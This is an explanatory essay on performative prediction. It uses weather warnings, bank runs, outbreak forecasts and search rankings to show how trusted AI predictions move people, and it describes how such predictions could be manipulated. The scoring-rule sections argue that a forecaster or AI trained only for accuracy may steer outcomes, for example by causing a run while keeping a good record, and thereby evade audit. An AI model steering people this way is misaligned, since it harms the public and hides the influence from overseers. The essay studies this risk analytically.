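# Manipulating trusted AI predictions to steer what populations and institutions do

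## How can a prediction move large numbers of people?

A prediction is a statement about an uncertain event or person. People use predictions to decide what to do before they know the outcome. A grower covers an orchard because a forecaster expects frost, and a bank refuses a loan because a statistical model rates the applicant as likely to default. Governments also rely on predictions when they order evacuations and close schools. AI systems now produce many of the predictions behind such decisions. Someone who manipulates a trusted prediction exploits that reliance, either by falsifying the prediction or by choosing it for its effect on behaviour.

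Predictions include forecasts, warnings and risk scores. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference list for people who work on weather hazards, defines a forecast as a statement of expected conditions for a particular period and area. A warning is a prediction that comes with a call to take protective action. A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person, place or asset is to suffer or cause some outcome, such as a credit score. People act on these predictions because of the reputation of the issuer, the body in whose name they appear. Most people who shelter from a tornado have never looked at a radar image; they shelter because they believe the weather service. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, said in a speech, WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026), that people trust official warnings because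 the public institutions behind them know the local risks and answer to the communities they serve.

### From the radar to the basement

The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) describes how tornado warnings are issued in the United States. Forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, a national office of the National Weather Service, combine weather observations, Doppler radar data and reports from human storm spotters with computer models of the atmosphere. When conditions favour tornadoes, they issue a watch, which typically lasts six to eight hours. Staff at local forecast offices then search the radar for a small region of intense rotation. If they find one, or a spotter sees a tornado, the office issues a warning that names the area at risk, the time, the hazard and the precautions to take. The warning goes out by siren, television, radio, phone app and Wireless Emergency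 Alert, a message that appears on mobile phones. People who receive it then decide whether to take shelter.

The chain therefore runs from measurement to model, issuer, channel and response. Some of those who respond are also issuers, since an emergency manager who receives a warning may then send out orders. A few radars and a handful of forecasters may supply warnings to perhaps tens of thousands of households, hardly any of which can check what they hear. A forecaster may notice a bad radar reading before it affects a warning, but a bad message in the alert channel reaches the public directly.

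### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no warning system has four possible results: a hit (a warning followed by the event), a false alarm (a warning with no event), a miss (an event with no warning), and what forecasters call a correct rejection (no warning and no event).

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example that can put numbers on these. A hazard such as a freezing day strikes one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The forecasting system has moderate skill: the odds of a warning are ten times higher on days when the hazard strikes than on days when it does not. Over 3,000 days, with the system at the setting that keeps average costs lowest, his formulas give roughly these counts:

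| | Hazard strikes | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 48 hits | 245 false alarms |
| No warning | 52 misses | 2,655 correct rejections |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are not followed by an event, here 245 out of 293, or 84%. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which is the share of event-free days that had a warning, here 245 out of 2,900, or a little over 8%. The rate makes the same system look better, so an issuer who wants to look careful will quote it instead of the ratio that a critic would use.

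Real warning services work with ratios not far below this one. According to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), the official American targets allow at most 71% of tornado warnings to be false alarms and call for tornadoes to spend, on average, at least 72% of their life under a warning.

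The weather service's targets for false alarms and detection conflict. It met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years after 2011 but kept missing its detection goal. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why detection got worse, but they cite research suggesting that after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters wanted stronger evidence before they would warn, so they issued fewer warnings and more tornadoes struck without one. If that is right, forecasters changed what whole towns were told by raising their own threshold for warning, whatever the radar showed.

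### When it pays to act

How many false alarms are too many depends on what protection costs. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the standard way to work this out, the cost-loss rule, to the early twentieth century. Suppose a household can board up its windows for 10, and an unprotected house would lose 100 in a storm. Boarding up costs 10 whether or not the storm arrives, while doing nothing costs, on average, 100 multiplied by the probability of the storm. At a probability of 5% the expected loss is 5, so waiting is cheaper; at 20% it is 20, so boarding up is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 10%, which is the household's response threshold, the probability above which it acts.

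The general rule is to act when *p* > *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is the cost of protection and *L* is the part of the loss that protection would avoid. If boards cost 10 and would save only 50 of a possible loss of 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%.

The rule explains why a system with an 84% false alarm ratio can be worth having. With the same costs of 10 and 100 applied to the table above, a household that never protects itself loses 100 on each of the 100 hazard days, for a total of 10,000, and one that protects itself every day spends 30,000. A household that follows the warnings spends 10 on each of 293 days and loses 100 on each of the 52 missed hazard days, for a total of 8,130. Each hit saves 90, which covers the cost of nine false alarms, and the table has only about five false alarms per hit. This calculation leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in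 which false alarms may reduce later trust. Because of that effect, Roulston and Smith (2004) found that an issuer can do better by warning at a threshold above the cost-loss ratio.

People differ widely in their thresholds. Richardson's examples from earlier studies are 3% for drying raisins, 2 to 5% for orchard growers, 1 to 12% for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Stephenson calls 10% typical for users of weather warnings.

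Suppose someone raises a published probability from 5% to 20%. The raisin grower was already protecting the crop at 5%, and a factory that would shut down only at 40% stays open, so neither changes course. The household with a 10% threshold and the road crew with a 12.5% threshold would have waited, but now they act. The edit changes the decisions only of those whose thresholds lie between the old figure and the new one. If *G*(*x*) is the share of a population with a threshold at or below *x*, the share that the edit moves is *G*(20%) − *G*(5%). If 300,000 of a region's million households have thresholds in that range, the edit changes what all 300,000 do.

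The size of a change to a forecast is a poor guide to its effect. Raising a probability from 5% to 20% probably moves far more people than raising it from 60% to 75%, because low thresholds for acting seem to be more common than high ones (Richardson infers this from general economic considerations and the few available studies). False figures are also hardest to expose at the low end of the scale. Good forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and only a run of cases can show whether they do. One day without the event can't show whether the right forecast was 5% or 20%, and even ten such days in a row would follow ten accurate 20% forecasts about one time in nine.

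A prediction can move many people at once when an institution acts on it at a fixed threshold. For example, a county may order evacuations when the forecast probability reaches a set level, or a lender may refuse everyone above a certain risk score. Altering a prediction enough to cross the threshold changes the decision for everyone that prediction covers.

The rule is a simplification, as Richardson acknowledges. It assumes that people can put numbers on what they stand to lose and that they care only about average long-run costs. Many care more about avoiding ruin. When Stephenson looked for the setting that best limits the worst monthly losses instead of the average, the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 23%, so cautious people have reason to act on weaker evidence than the rule requires. Few households do the calculation at all. But the rule correctly represents a population as a range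 of thresholds, and developers of AI weather models use it to value their forecasts. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI forecasts of rain and wind provide little if any value to users with thresholds below 1%, who have the most to lose.

### How far official forecasters rely on AI

AI predictions have quickly become part of official hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, its head of operations, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast. A traditional model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model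 starts from the same current conditions but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather, which takes far less computing.

Google DeepMind (2026) says its AI model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), which summarizes the National Hurricane Center's own review of the 2025 season, puts DeepMind's forecasts ahead of most other guidance in the Atlantic. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by early September 2026 DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. They were ahead at most lead times for the second year running, while the two were about level on storm strength. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer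 Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett still advises people to follow the official forecast, which he calls more skilful than any single model, though the track results no longer support that claim.

Lowry also gives the best argument for keeping human forecasters. Models can swing from one run to the next, and DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii that month, jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The center's forecasters moved their track gradually. They knowingly give up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials cannot plan a large evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. So even an honest issuer shapes its published forecast partly around the decisions people will base on it.

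Other weather services are also adopting AI. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* lists AI-based or hybrid systems in operational forecasting at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and at the national services of Germany, Canada and the United States. Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, reports that Kenya's meteorological office is experimenting with a machine-learning tool that corrects forecasts two to six weeks ahead. In the hurricane case, the AI model reaches the public through the center's forecast, so a household in Florida that trusts the center also trusts whatever the model contributed. Brown's specialists decide which models suit a given storm and check them against live aircraft and satellite data. That should catch a large error, but it is probably a weaker guard against a small, plausible one, particularly from a model that forecasters have learned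 to respect.

### Three ways to turn a prediction into a lever

A person can try to move others by falsifying a prediction, corrupting either the measurements that go into the model or the model itself. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) discuss who might gain from this in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Centre. Forecasts affect commodity prices and energy trading, and climate projections affect insurance costs and the value of property on flood plains. They know of no such attack on a working forecasting system and think one would take considerable expertise and sustained effort, but that even the possibility could damage trust.

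A prediction can move large numbers of people without being false. If a trusted agency forecasts a petrol shortage, drivers fill their tanks and the pumps run dry. If it forecasts normal supply, drivers don't rush to buy and the pumps stay full, so either forecast would come true. When a prediction is performative, meaning that publishing it changes the outcome it predicts, the issuer may be able to choose from several accurate predictions the one whose consequences it prefers. Checking the forecast against later events would find no error.

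The third way is to exploit people's trust in the issuer. A minister can press forecasters to raise, soften or withhold a figure, and an impostor can send a fake official alert. Neither needs access to the model, so improving the model doesn't prevent this. WMO (2025) stresses the importance of a "single official and authoritative voice" for weather warnings. This is good advice because competing warnings confuse people, but it also gives more influence to anyone who manages to control or imitate that voice.

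The household with the 10% threshold boards up its windows when the forecast says 20%, whether the cause is a real storm, a broken sensor, a programming mistake or sabotage. As long as nobody knows the cause, an honest error has the same effects as a manipulation, so accidents are evidence of what manipulation could do. They may understate the immediate harm, because accidents happen at random moments and issuers usually hurry to correct them, while a manipulator can choose the timing and direction and may try to delay the correction. Accidents are even weaker evidence of what happens once the cause is known, because people may forgive a mistake more readily than a lie.

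## When does a forecast make itself true or false?

A performative forecast, one that changes the outcome it predicts, is self-fulfilling if people's reactions make that outcome more likely and self-negating if they make it less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

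Comparing such forecasts with later events can mislead, because the forecaster helped to cause those events. An honest forecaster can look incompetent when its warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicted, and a harmful one can build up an excellent record by bringing about what it predicts.

### The bank that failed because people expected it to

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the term with a parable about a solvent bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, whose depositors hear a rumour that it cannot pay. They queue to withdraw their money, which frightens other depositors, until the bank really cannot pay. Such a prophecy is false at the start and becomes true because people believe it. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, a result Merton called a "reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal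 prophecy" that prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote.

The sociologist Michael Biggs later tightened the definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), requiring that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause. The depositors, for example, think the bank failed because it was insolvent, when it failed because they withdrew their money. Driving on the left in Britain doesn't count, since every driver knows that the custom holds only because other drivers follow it. Biggs also drops Merton's condition that the belief be false at the outset, which is hard to apply when there was no settled fact to be wrong about. He asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. A teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted may set harder work and show more warmth, and the pupil does well. If the same pupil would have done poorly under a teacher who expected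 little, the expectation was self-fulfilling.

That question is hard to answer from a record of predictions that came true, because banks also fail when they really are insolvent. Biggs writes that researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the belief in an experiment or by finding a case where they know in hindsight that the belief was false. For banks, they can also use statistics. If a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks do not predict its failure, a self-fulfilling run becomes a plausible explanation. The mathematical work on forecasts keeps his counterfactual but not his condition about mistaken causes. Depositors may know that their bank is sound and still run because each expects the others to.

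Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on whether people want to do what others do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "trackers", such as bank depositors, who act as they expect others to act, and "hermits", such as drivers choosing between two routes, who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker, any forecast of their behaviour that they fully believe will come true. If a substantial share are hermits, and people correct their expectations gradually after each mistake, behaviour returns to the same balance whatever the forecaster published. A false traffic forecast may therefore do harm for only a few days, whereas a false rumour about a bank can do permanent damage.

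### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon, separately, in work on election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis is the published forecast *p* and the vertical axis is the outcome that follows it, *R*(*p*), both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct where *R*(*p*) = *p*, which is the diagonal of the square. The curve *R* runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecast published at that value comes true.

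Suppose that a severe outbreak has an 80% chance of happening if the health agency publishes a forecast of zero, and that higher forecasts persuade more people to take precautions, so that publishing a forecast of *p* makes the chance 0.8 − 0.7*p*. If the agency publishes 80%, the chance falls to 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.24. The forecast looks badly wrong, although publishing it cut the risk by 70% compared with a forecast of zero. The only forecast that comes true solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.7*p*, which gives 0.8/1.7, or about 47%. Publishing 47% leaves the chance of an outbreak almost twice as high as publishing 80% does.

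The agency can reach 47% without knowing the formula. If each season it publishes the outbreak frequency that its last forecast led to, its forecasts run 80%, 24%, 63%, 36%, 55%, 42% and so on, with each swing 30% smaller than the one before. If the public reacted more strongly, so that a forecast of *p* led to an outbreak frequency of 1 − *p*, the agency's forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although a forecast of 50% would have been correct. If it instead published the average outbreak frequency over all past seasons, its forecasts would settle at 50%.

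The 1954 result is narrower than it looks. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster who wants to find the meeting point in advance must know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

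The no-jump condition also fails whenever an institution acts at a fixed threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised Covid example. If the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and no wave comes. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and the wave arrives. Every forecast from 0 to 100% is therefore wrong, which is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

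They avoid this by making a conditional forecast, which predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions can be correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of pollution. A conditional forecast works only if the condition covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome. If a forecast conditional only on a government order frightens people into staying home without one, it still affects the number of cases it predicts.

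Once the government orders distancing, nobody observes what would have happened without it. Boeken and colleagues distinguish a forecast's accuracy under the condition that occurs from its accuracy under conditions that don't, and ordinary checks test only the first. A forecaster who wanted distancing could therefore exaggerate the wave that would come without it, and the data would never contradict the claim.

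### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Only one forecast could come true in the outbreak, but in other situations several could. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 10% if a trusted newspaper forecasts a chance below 50%, and 95% if it forecasts 50% or more. Then a forecast of 10% would be correct, and so would a forecast of 95%.

Accuracy does not settle which to publish, or rather it settles it badly. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 when there is no run and 0.81 when there is one, so on average it scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The same sum for other published figures gives:

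| Published chance of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

A forecaster whose readers or employer judge it on accuracy does best by publishing the figure that causes the run. A correct forecast *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, where lower is better. This score is small when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and it ignores depositors' losses. It has no built-in bias towards disaster, and would favor the reassuring forecast if a run had a 4% chance on a quiet day rather than 10%, because that forecast would then score 0.038.

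The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their forecasts influence events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for such forecasts, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published.

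In their bank example, readers respond smoothly to the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct if published. Their formula implies that a newspaper that publishes 59% and keeps revising its figure to match events will slide down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% will climb to 90%. A push of two points at the right moment can therefore determine which forecast the newspaper settles on, and how likely a run becomes. Publishing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives the best Brier score, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 90%. A forecaster that pursued only the score would therefore make a run likely and overstate its probability. An AI system trained for accuracy faces the same incentive.

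### Learning and steering

The machine-learning version of the problem dates from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, its parameters *θ*, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Standard theory assumes that the cases come from one fixed probability distribution, whichever model is in use. The 2020 paper replaces this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results once people respond to model *θ*. A loss function, loss(*z*; *θ*), measures how badly the model does on a case *z*, and squared error is one example. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

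PR(*θ*) = E[loss(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Because *θ* appears both in the loss and in the distribution, a model can achieve a low risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by writing Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) for the average loss of a new model *θ* on the cases that arise under the model *φ* now in use:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))].

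The term before the bracket is small when the new model fits the world as it is, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is negative when the new model shifts people into behaviour that it can predict more easily. Choosing a prediction for its effect on behaviour is steering. Suppose a newspaper now publishes a forecast of 10% for a bank. A forecast of 95% would do very badly on today's calm depositors, with an average loss of 0.8125. But publishing it would change the depositors' behaviour, making the bracket −0.765. The sum is 0.0475, the score in the table, and all of the improvement over the current forecast's 0.09 comes from steering.

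The formalism also gives two meanings to the idea of a best model. A model *s* is performatively stable if no alternative does better on the data that *s* itself produces:

Risk(*s*, *D*(*s*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*s*)) for every *θ*.

A model *b* is performatively optimal if no alternative does better when each model faces the data that it would produce:

Risk(*b*, *D*(*b*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) for every *θ*.

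For the bank, forecasts of 10% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal, even though it ruins the depositors. For the outbreak, the stable forecast is 47.1%. The optimal one is 47.9%, and publishing it makes the chance of an outbreak 46.5%. This slight overstatement moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the outbreak a little easier to predict. The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts is tiny here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal.

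Stability matters in practice because routine retraining can lead to it. Companies retrain a model when its predictions drift, using data that people produced while responding to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. With squared error, as in the outbreak example, a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point, and the example's 0.7 meets that condition. If any of the conditions isn't met, retraining can fail to converge, as it did for the agency that swung between 80% and 20%.

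More cautious updating avoids the problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that every online learning method with low regret converges to stability, however people respond. A method has low regret if its average loss per round ends up close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. So ordinary engineering tends to produce models that look correct on their own data. Certifying that a model is optimal is much harder, because those data generally don't show how people would have behaved under a different model.

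### Why a good record does not show that a forecaster is harmless

Morgenstern doubted that anyone could forecast social events accurately, and the 1954 papers proved only that correct forecasts exist when people respond smoothly. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always find valid forecasts efficiently, without knowing how people respond and even if their responses change abruptly. He assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that predictions can change outcomes but not the facts that go into the model. For example, a heart-risk score may affect whether a patient has a heart attack, but not whether she smoked in the past.

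A valid forecast in his sense is calibrated both overall and within every group on a chosen list, such as smokers. In his method, the forecaster repeatedly publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and corrects itself. One algorithm he uses, K29, adds up the forecaster's past errors, giving most weight to cases and forecasts like the present one, and chooses the next forecast so that this total is zero. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to spoil it, so it also covers any public reaction. After *n* rounds, the final forecaster picks at random among the *n* rules used along the way. With a suitable algorithm, its errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

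Random choice explains how Perdomo can promise a valid forecast where Boeken and colleagues find none. In their Covid example, the forecaster can toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or slightly more. A wave always follows the 50% forecast and never follows the higher one, so waves come half the time, as forecast. An auditor who groups all forecasts of "about 50%" will find nothing wrong, but the forecasts are useless to the public because they give no hint of which seasons will bring a wave.

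In a similar example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A valid forecaster hovers at 50% and has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. Publishing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01. Perdomo takes this to mean that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But publishing 100% would make the event happen 99% of the time, also with an error of 0.01. Someone who controlled this predictor could therefore make the event nearly certain or nearly impossible with the same low error.

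An auditor might check a hundred banks to which the newspaper gave a 95% chance of a run and find that about 95 of them had runs. This excellent record would look the same whether the newspaper had spotted 95 doomed banks or caused the runs itself. Perdomo notes that someone who sees only the data produced under a valid forecaster may well believe that it is not influencing events at all. To find out whether the newspaper caused the runs, the auditor would need Biggs's counterfactual, which is what happened to similar banks when the newspaper published something else. A good record is still useful because it rules out a forecaster who is simply wrong, but it cannot rule out one who caused what it predicted.

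The theorem applies only to averages over many rounds in which people respond in the same way each time. It does not guarantee that the published figure will be right for a one-off event, such as an evacuation or an election.

### When accuracy leaves everyone worse off

In the bank example, the forecaster caused harm by choosing between two correct forecasts. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster can also bring about a bad outcome without choosing it. The paper studies a game called a collective risk dilemma. Each player starts with a sum of money and can cooperate by giving up part of it. If too few cooperate, everyone risks losing the whole sum.

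In a game with 100 players, each player starts with 100 and can cooperate at a cost of 20. If fewer than 50 cooperate, players face a 40% chance of losing everything. If exactly 50 cooperate, they keep 80 each, the others keep 100, and the group's total is 9,000. If nobody cooperates, each player can expect to keep 60, for a total of 6,000. A player gains by cooperating only if they expect exactly 49 others to do so, because only then does their contribution decide whether the group meets the target.

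A forecaster now publishes the names of the players it expects to cooperate, and the players believe it. If it names 50 people, each of them expects 49 others to cooperate and joins them, the rest see that they aren't needed, and the forecast comes true. If it names 60, every player concludes that the target will be met without them, and nobody cooperates. If it names 49, the other 51 each think they are the missing person and cooperate, but the 49 named players do not. When the forecaster then names those 51, all 100 players think the target will be met without them, and nobody cooperates. From then on it predicts that nobody will cooperate, and that forecast keeps coming true.

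Of the 101 possible starting numbers, only the number 50 avoids the collapse. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone belongs to one group and trusts the forecaster, retraining for accuracy settles within two steps, and the probability that it settles on zero cooperation approaches 1 as the group grows. In simulations with 20 players linked in a network, predictors trained for accuracy again produced very low cooperation unless the target was only 20% or 30% of each group. Predictors trained for the group's welfare left the players better off but were less accurate.

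The players in this model calculate their best reply exactly. Real people are more forgiving and less consistent, and some give even when their contribution isn't needed, so the collapse after one round is probably an artefact of the model. But with real people, "nobody will cooperate" and "these 50 will cooperate" are still equally accurate forecasts, and judging them only on accuracy gives no reason to prefer the second.

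Góis and colleagues conclude that a forecaster with this much influence is partly designing the game, whether or not it means to. They consider it unethical to deliberately publish a false forecast, but when several forecasts would be true, someone has to choose among them. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who distinguishes two ways of handling that choice. A forecaster can look for stable, accurate predictions and try to limit its own influence, or it can accept that influence and take responsibility for the consequences. The first approach sounds more neutral, but in this game it leads to the worst result. The second requires the forecaster to decide what is good for other people, which a manipulator would also claim to be doing.

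### Where the effect runs out

All of these results depend on how strongly people react. If people reacted a tenth as strongly as before, so that the outbreak's chance were 0.8 − 0.07*p*, publishing 80% would lead to a chance of 74.4%, an error few users would notice. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the possible gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens. If a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome's probability by less than one point, only one forecast can come true, so a manipulator can't choose among several true forecasts and would have to publish a false one.

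A weak reaction on average is not enough to guarantee this. In the bank example, raising the published figure from 10% to 49% has no effect, but raising it one more point, to 50%, changes the outcome almost completely. Institutions that act at a fixed threshold create such jumps, as do crowds in which people watch each other. Finding out how strongly real people and institutions react requires field evidence, including measures of performative power, which is how much the controller of a predictor can change behaviour through its predictions.

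Distrust weakens the effect too. Suppose depositors doubt the newspaper, so a high figure raises the chance of a run from 10% to only 52.5%, half the original increase. A forecast of 95% is then false. The alarming forecast that comes true is 52.5%, and its average Brier score is 0.249, so a forecaster judged on accuracy would now publish the reassuring 10%. The newspaper's incentive to cause the run disappears once the effect falls below about 94% of its original strength. Below about 47%, no alarming forecast comes true.

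Distrust protects people from forecasts that turn out wrong, but not necessarily from harmful ones. In the model of Góis and colleagues, players trust the forecaster less after each mistake. A forecaster that aims for the players' welfare sometimes has to lose trust and then rebuild it. In an example with three players in a chain, it predicts less cooperation than will occur, so that the middle player believes another contribution is needed. The health agency that prevented an outbreak by publishing 80% would also lose credibility, because its forecast turned out wrong. A forecaster that predicts universal selfishness, however, makes no mistakes, and the players' trust in it approaches 100%.

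Forecasts have no effect on some events. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, and forecasting a hurricane does not change its path. The track errors of AI hurricane models are therefore good evidence of their skill. A falsified storm forecast cannot make itself true either, and comparing enough such forecasts with the storms' actual paths would expose the falsification. But a hurricane forecast does affect evacuation, traffic on the coast road, queues for petrol and the number of deaths. A forecast of hundreds of deaths may prompt an evacuation that prevents almost all of them, after which critics call the forecast alarmist.

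Forecasts can affect some natural events through the actions people take in response. Dam operators who expect a flood may release water early and lower the river's peak, and Perdomo points out that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather. Risk scores usually have more influence on the outcomes they predict. A lender that charges more to borrowers with bad scores makes their payments harder to meet, and some of the defaults that follow will count as correct predictions.

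## How strongly do predictions change what people and institutions do?

To measure how much a prediction changes behaviour, a researcher compares what people do under one prediction with what similar people do under another. *Performative Power* (2022) turns that comparison into a measure for companies whose predictions reach many people. Write *a*₀ for what the company does now, *A* for a set of other things it could do, and *z*(*q*, *a*) for how person or case *q* behaves when the company does *a*. Performative power over a population *Q* is then

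PP = max over *a* in *A* of (1/|*Q*|) Σ E|*z*(*q*, *a*₀) − *z*(*q*, *a*)|,

where the sum runs over every *q* in *Q* and E averages over chance. In words, it is the average change in behaviour that the company could cause by switching to the alternative that changes behaviour most. The measure does not depend on why people respond, so it counts trust, haste and habit alike.

### Moving a search result down one place

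A search ranking is in effect a prediction of which page the user wants. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how many clicks Google could redirect by changing the order. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's computer. Each time one of the 85 volunteers searched, the extension hid the results for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some searches kept Google's order. In others the extension swapped two of the top three results, or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. The volunteers' everyday searches produced 45,625 usable clicks over five months from September 2023, almost 99% of them on Google.

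The page that Google ranked first got 43% of clicks when it stayed there and 24% when the extension moved it to second place, so the order alone decided whether the user clicked on that page in at least 19 of every 100 cases. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 points. The order may affect more clicks than this, because opposite changes in users' clicks cancel out in an average, and because Google could make bigger changes to the order.

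Whichever page was listed first got the most clicks on average. A bad ranking would therefore look about right to an engineer who checked it against click data. That makes it close to performatively stable, the property that routine retraining tends to produce. Users did exercise some judgement, since Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the pages the extension put there.

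In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in an eye-catching box. On searches where such boxes appeared, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that moving the first result down one place, with boxes and advertisements above it, cut its clicks by 66%. Those searches made up only 3.2% of the data, so this figure is less reliable than the others. The researchers had also contacted the volunteers personally, which is a poor way to sample the public. But the Commission's own evidence for Britain showed a similar loss when a result dropped two places, so the main finding probably holds for ordinary users.

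Search advertisements have a much smaller effect in absolute terms. *Performative Power* draws on an earlier study in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per viewing by 0.0048, from a base of about 0.023. That is 21% more clicks, but only about five viewers in a thousand acted differently.

### Predictions attributed to AI

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people would give up money because they believed that an AI had predicted their behaviour. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant does not know the prediction and cannot change the contents, so taking both boxes always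 pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. Someone who takes only Box B presumably feels that the AI will have foreseen the choice.

In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar when an "AI system" had filled Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up in the AI conditions and 15% when Box B was filled by chance. The researchers used no predictive AI, so the label alone raised the share by 15 to 30 percentage points.

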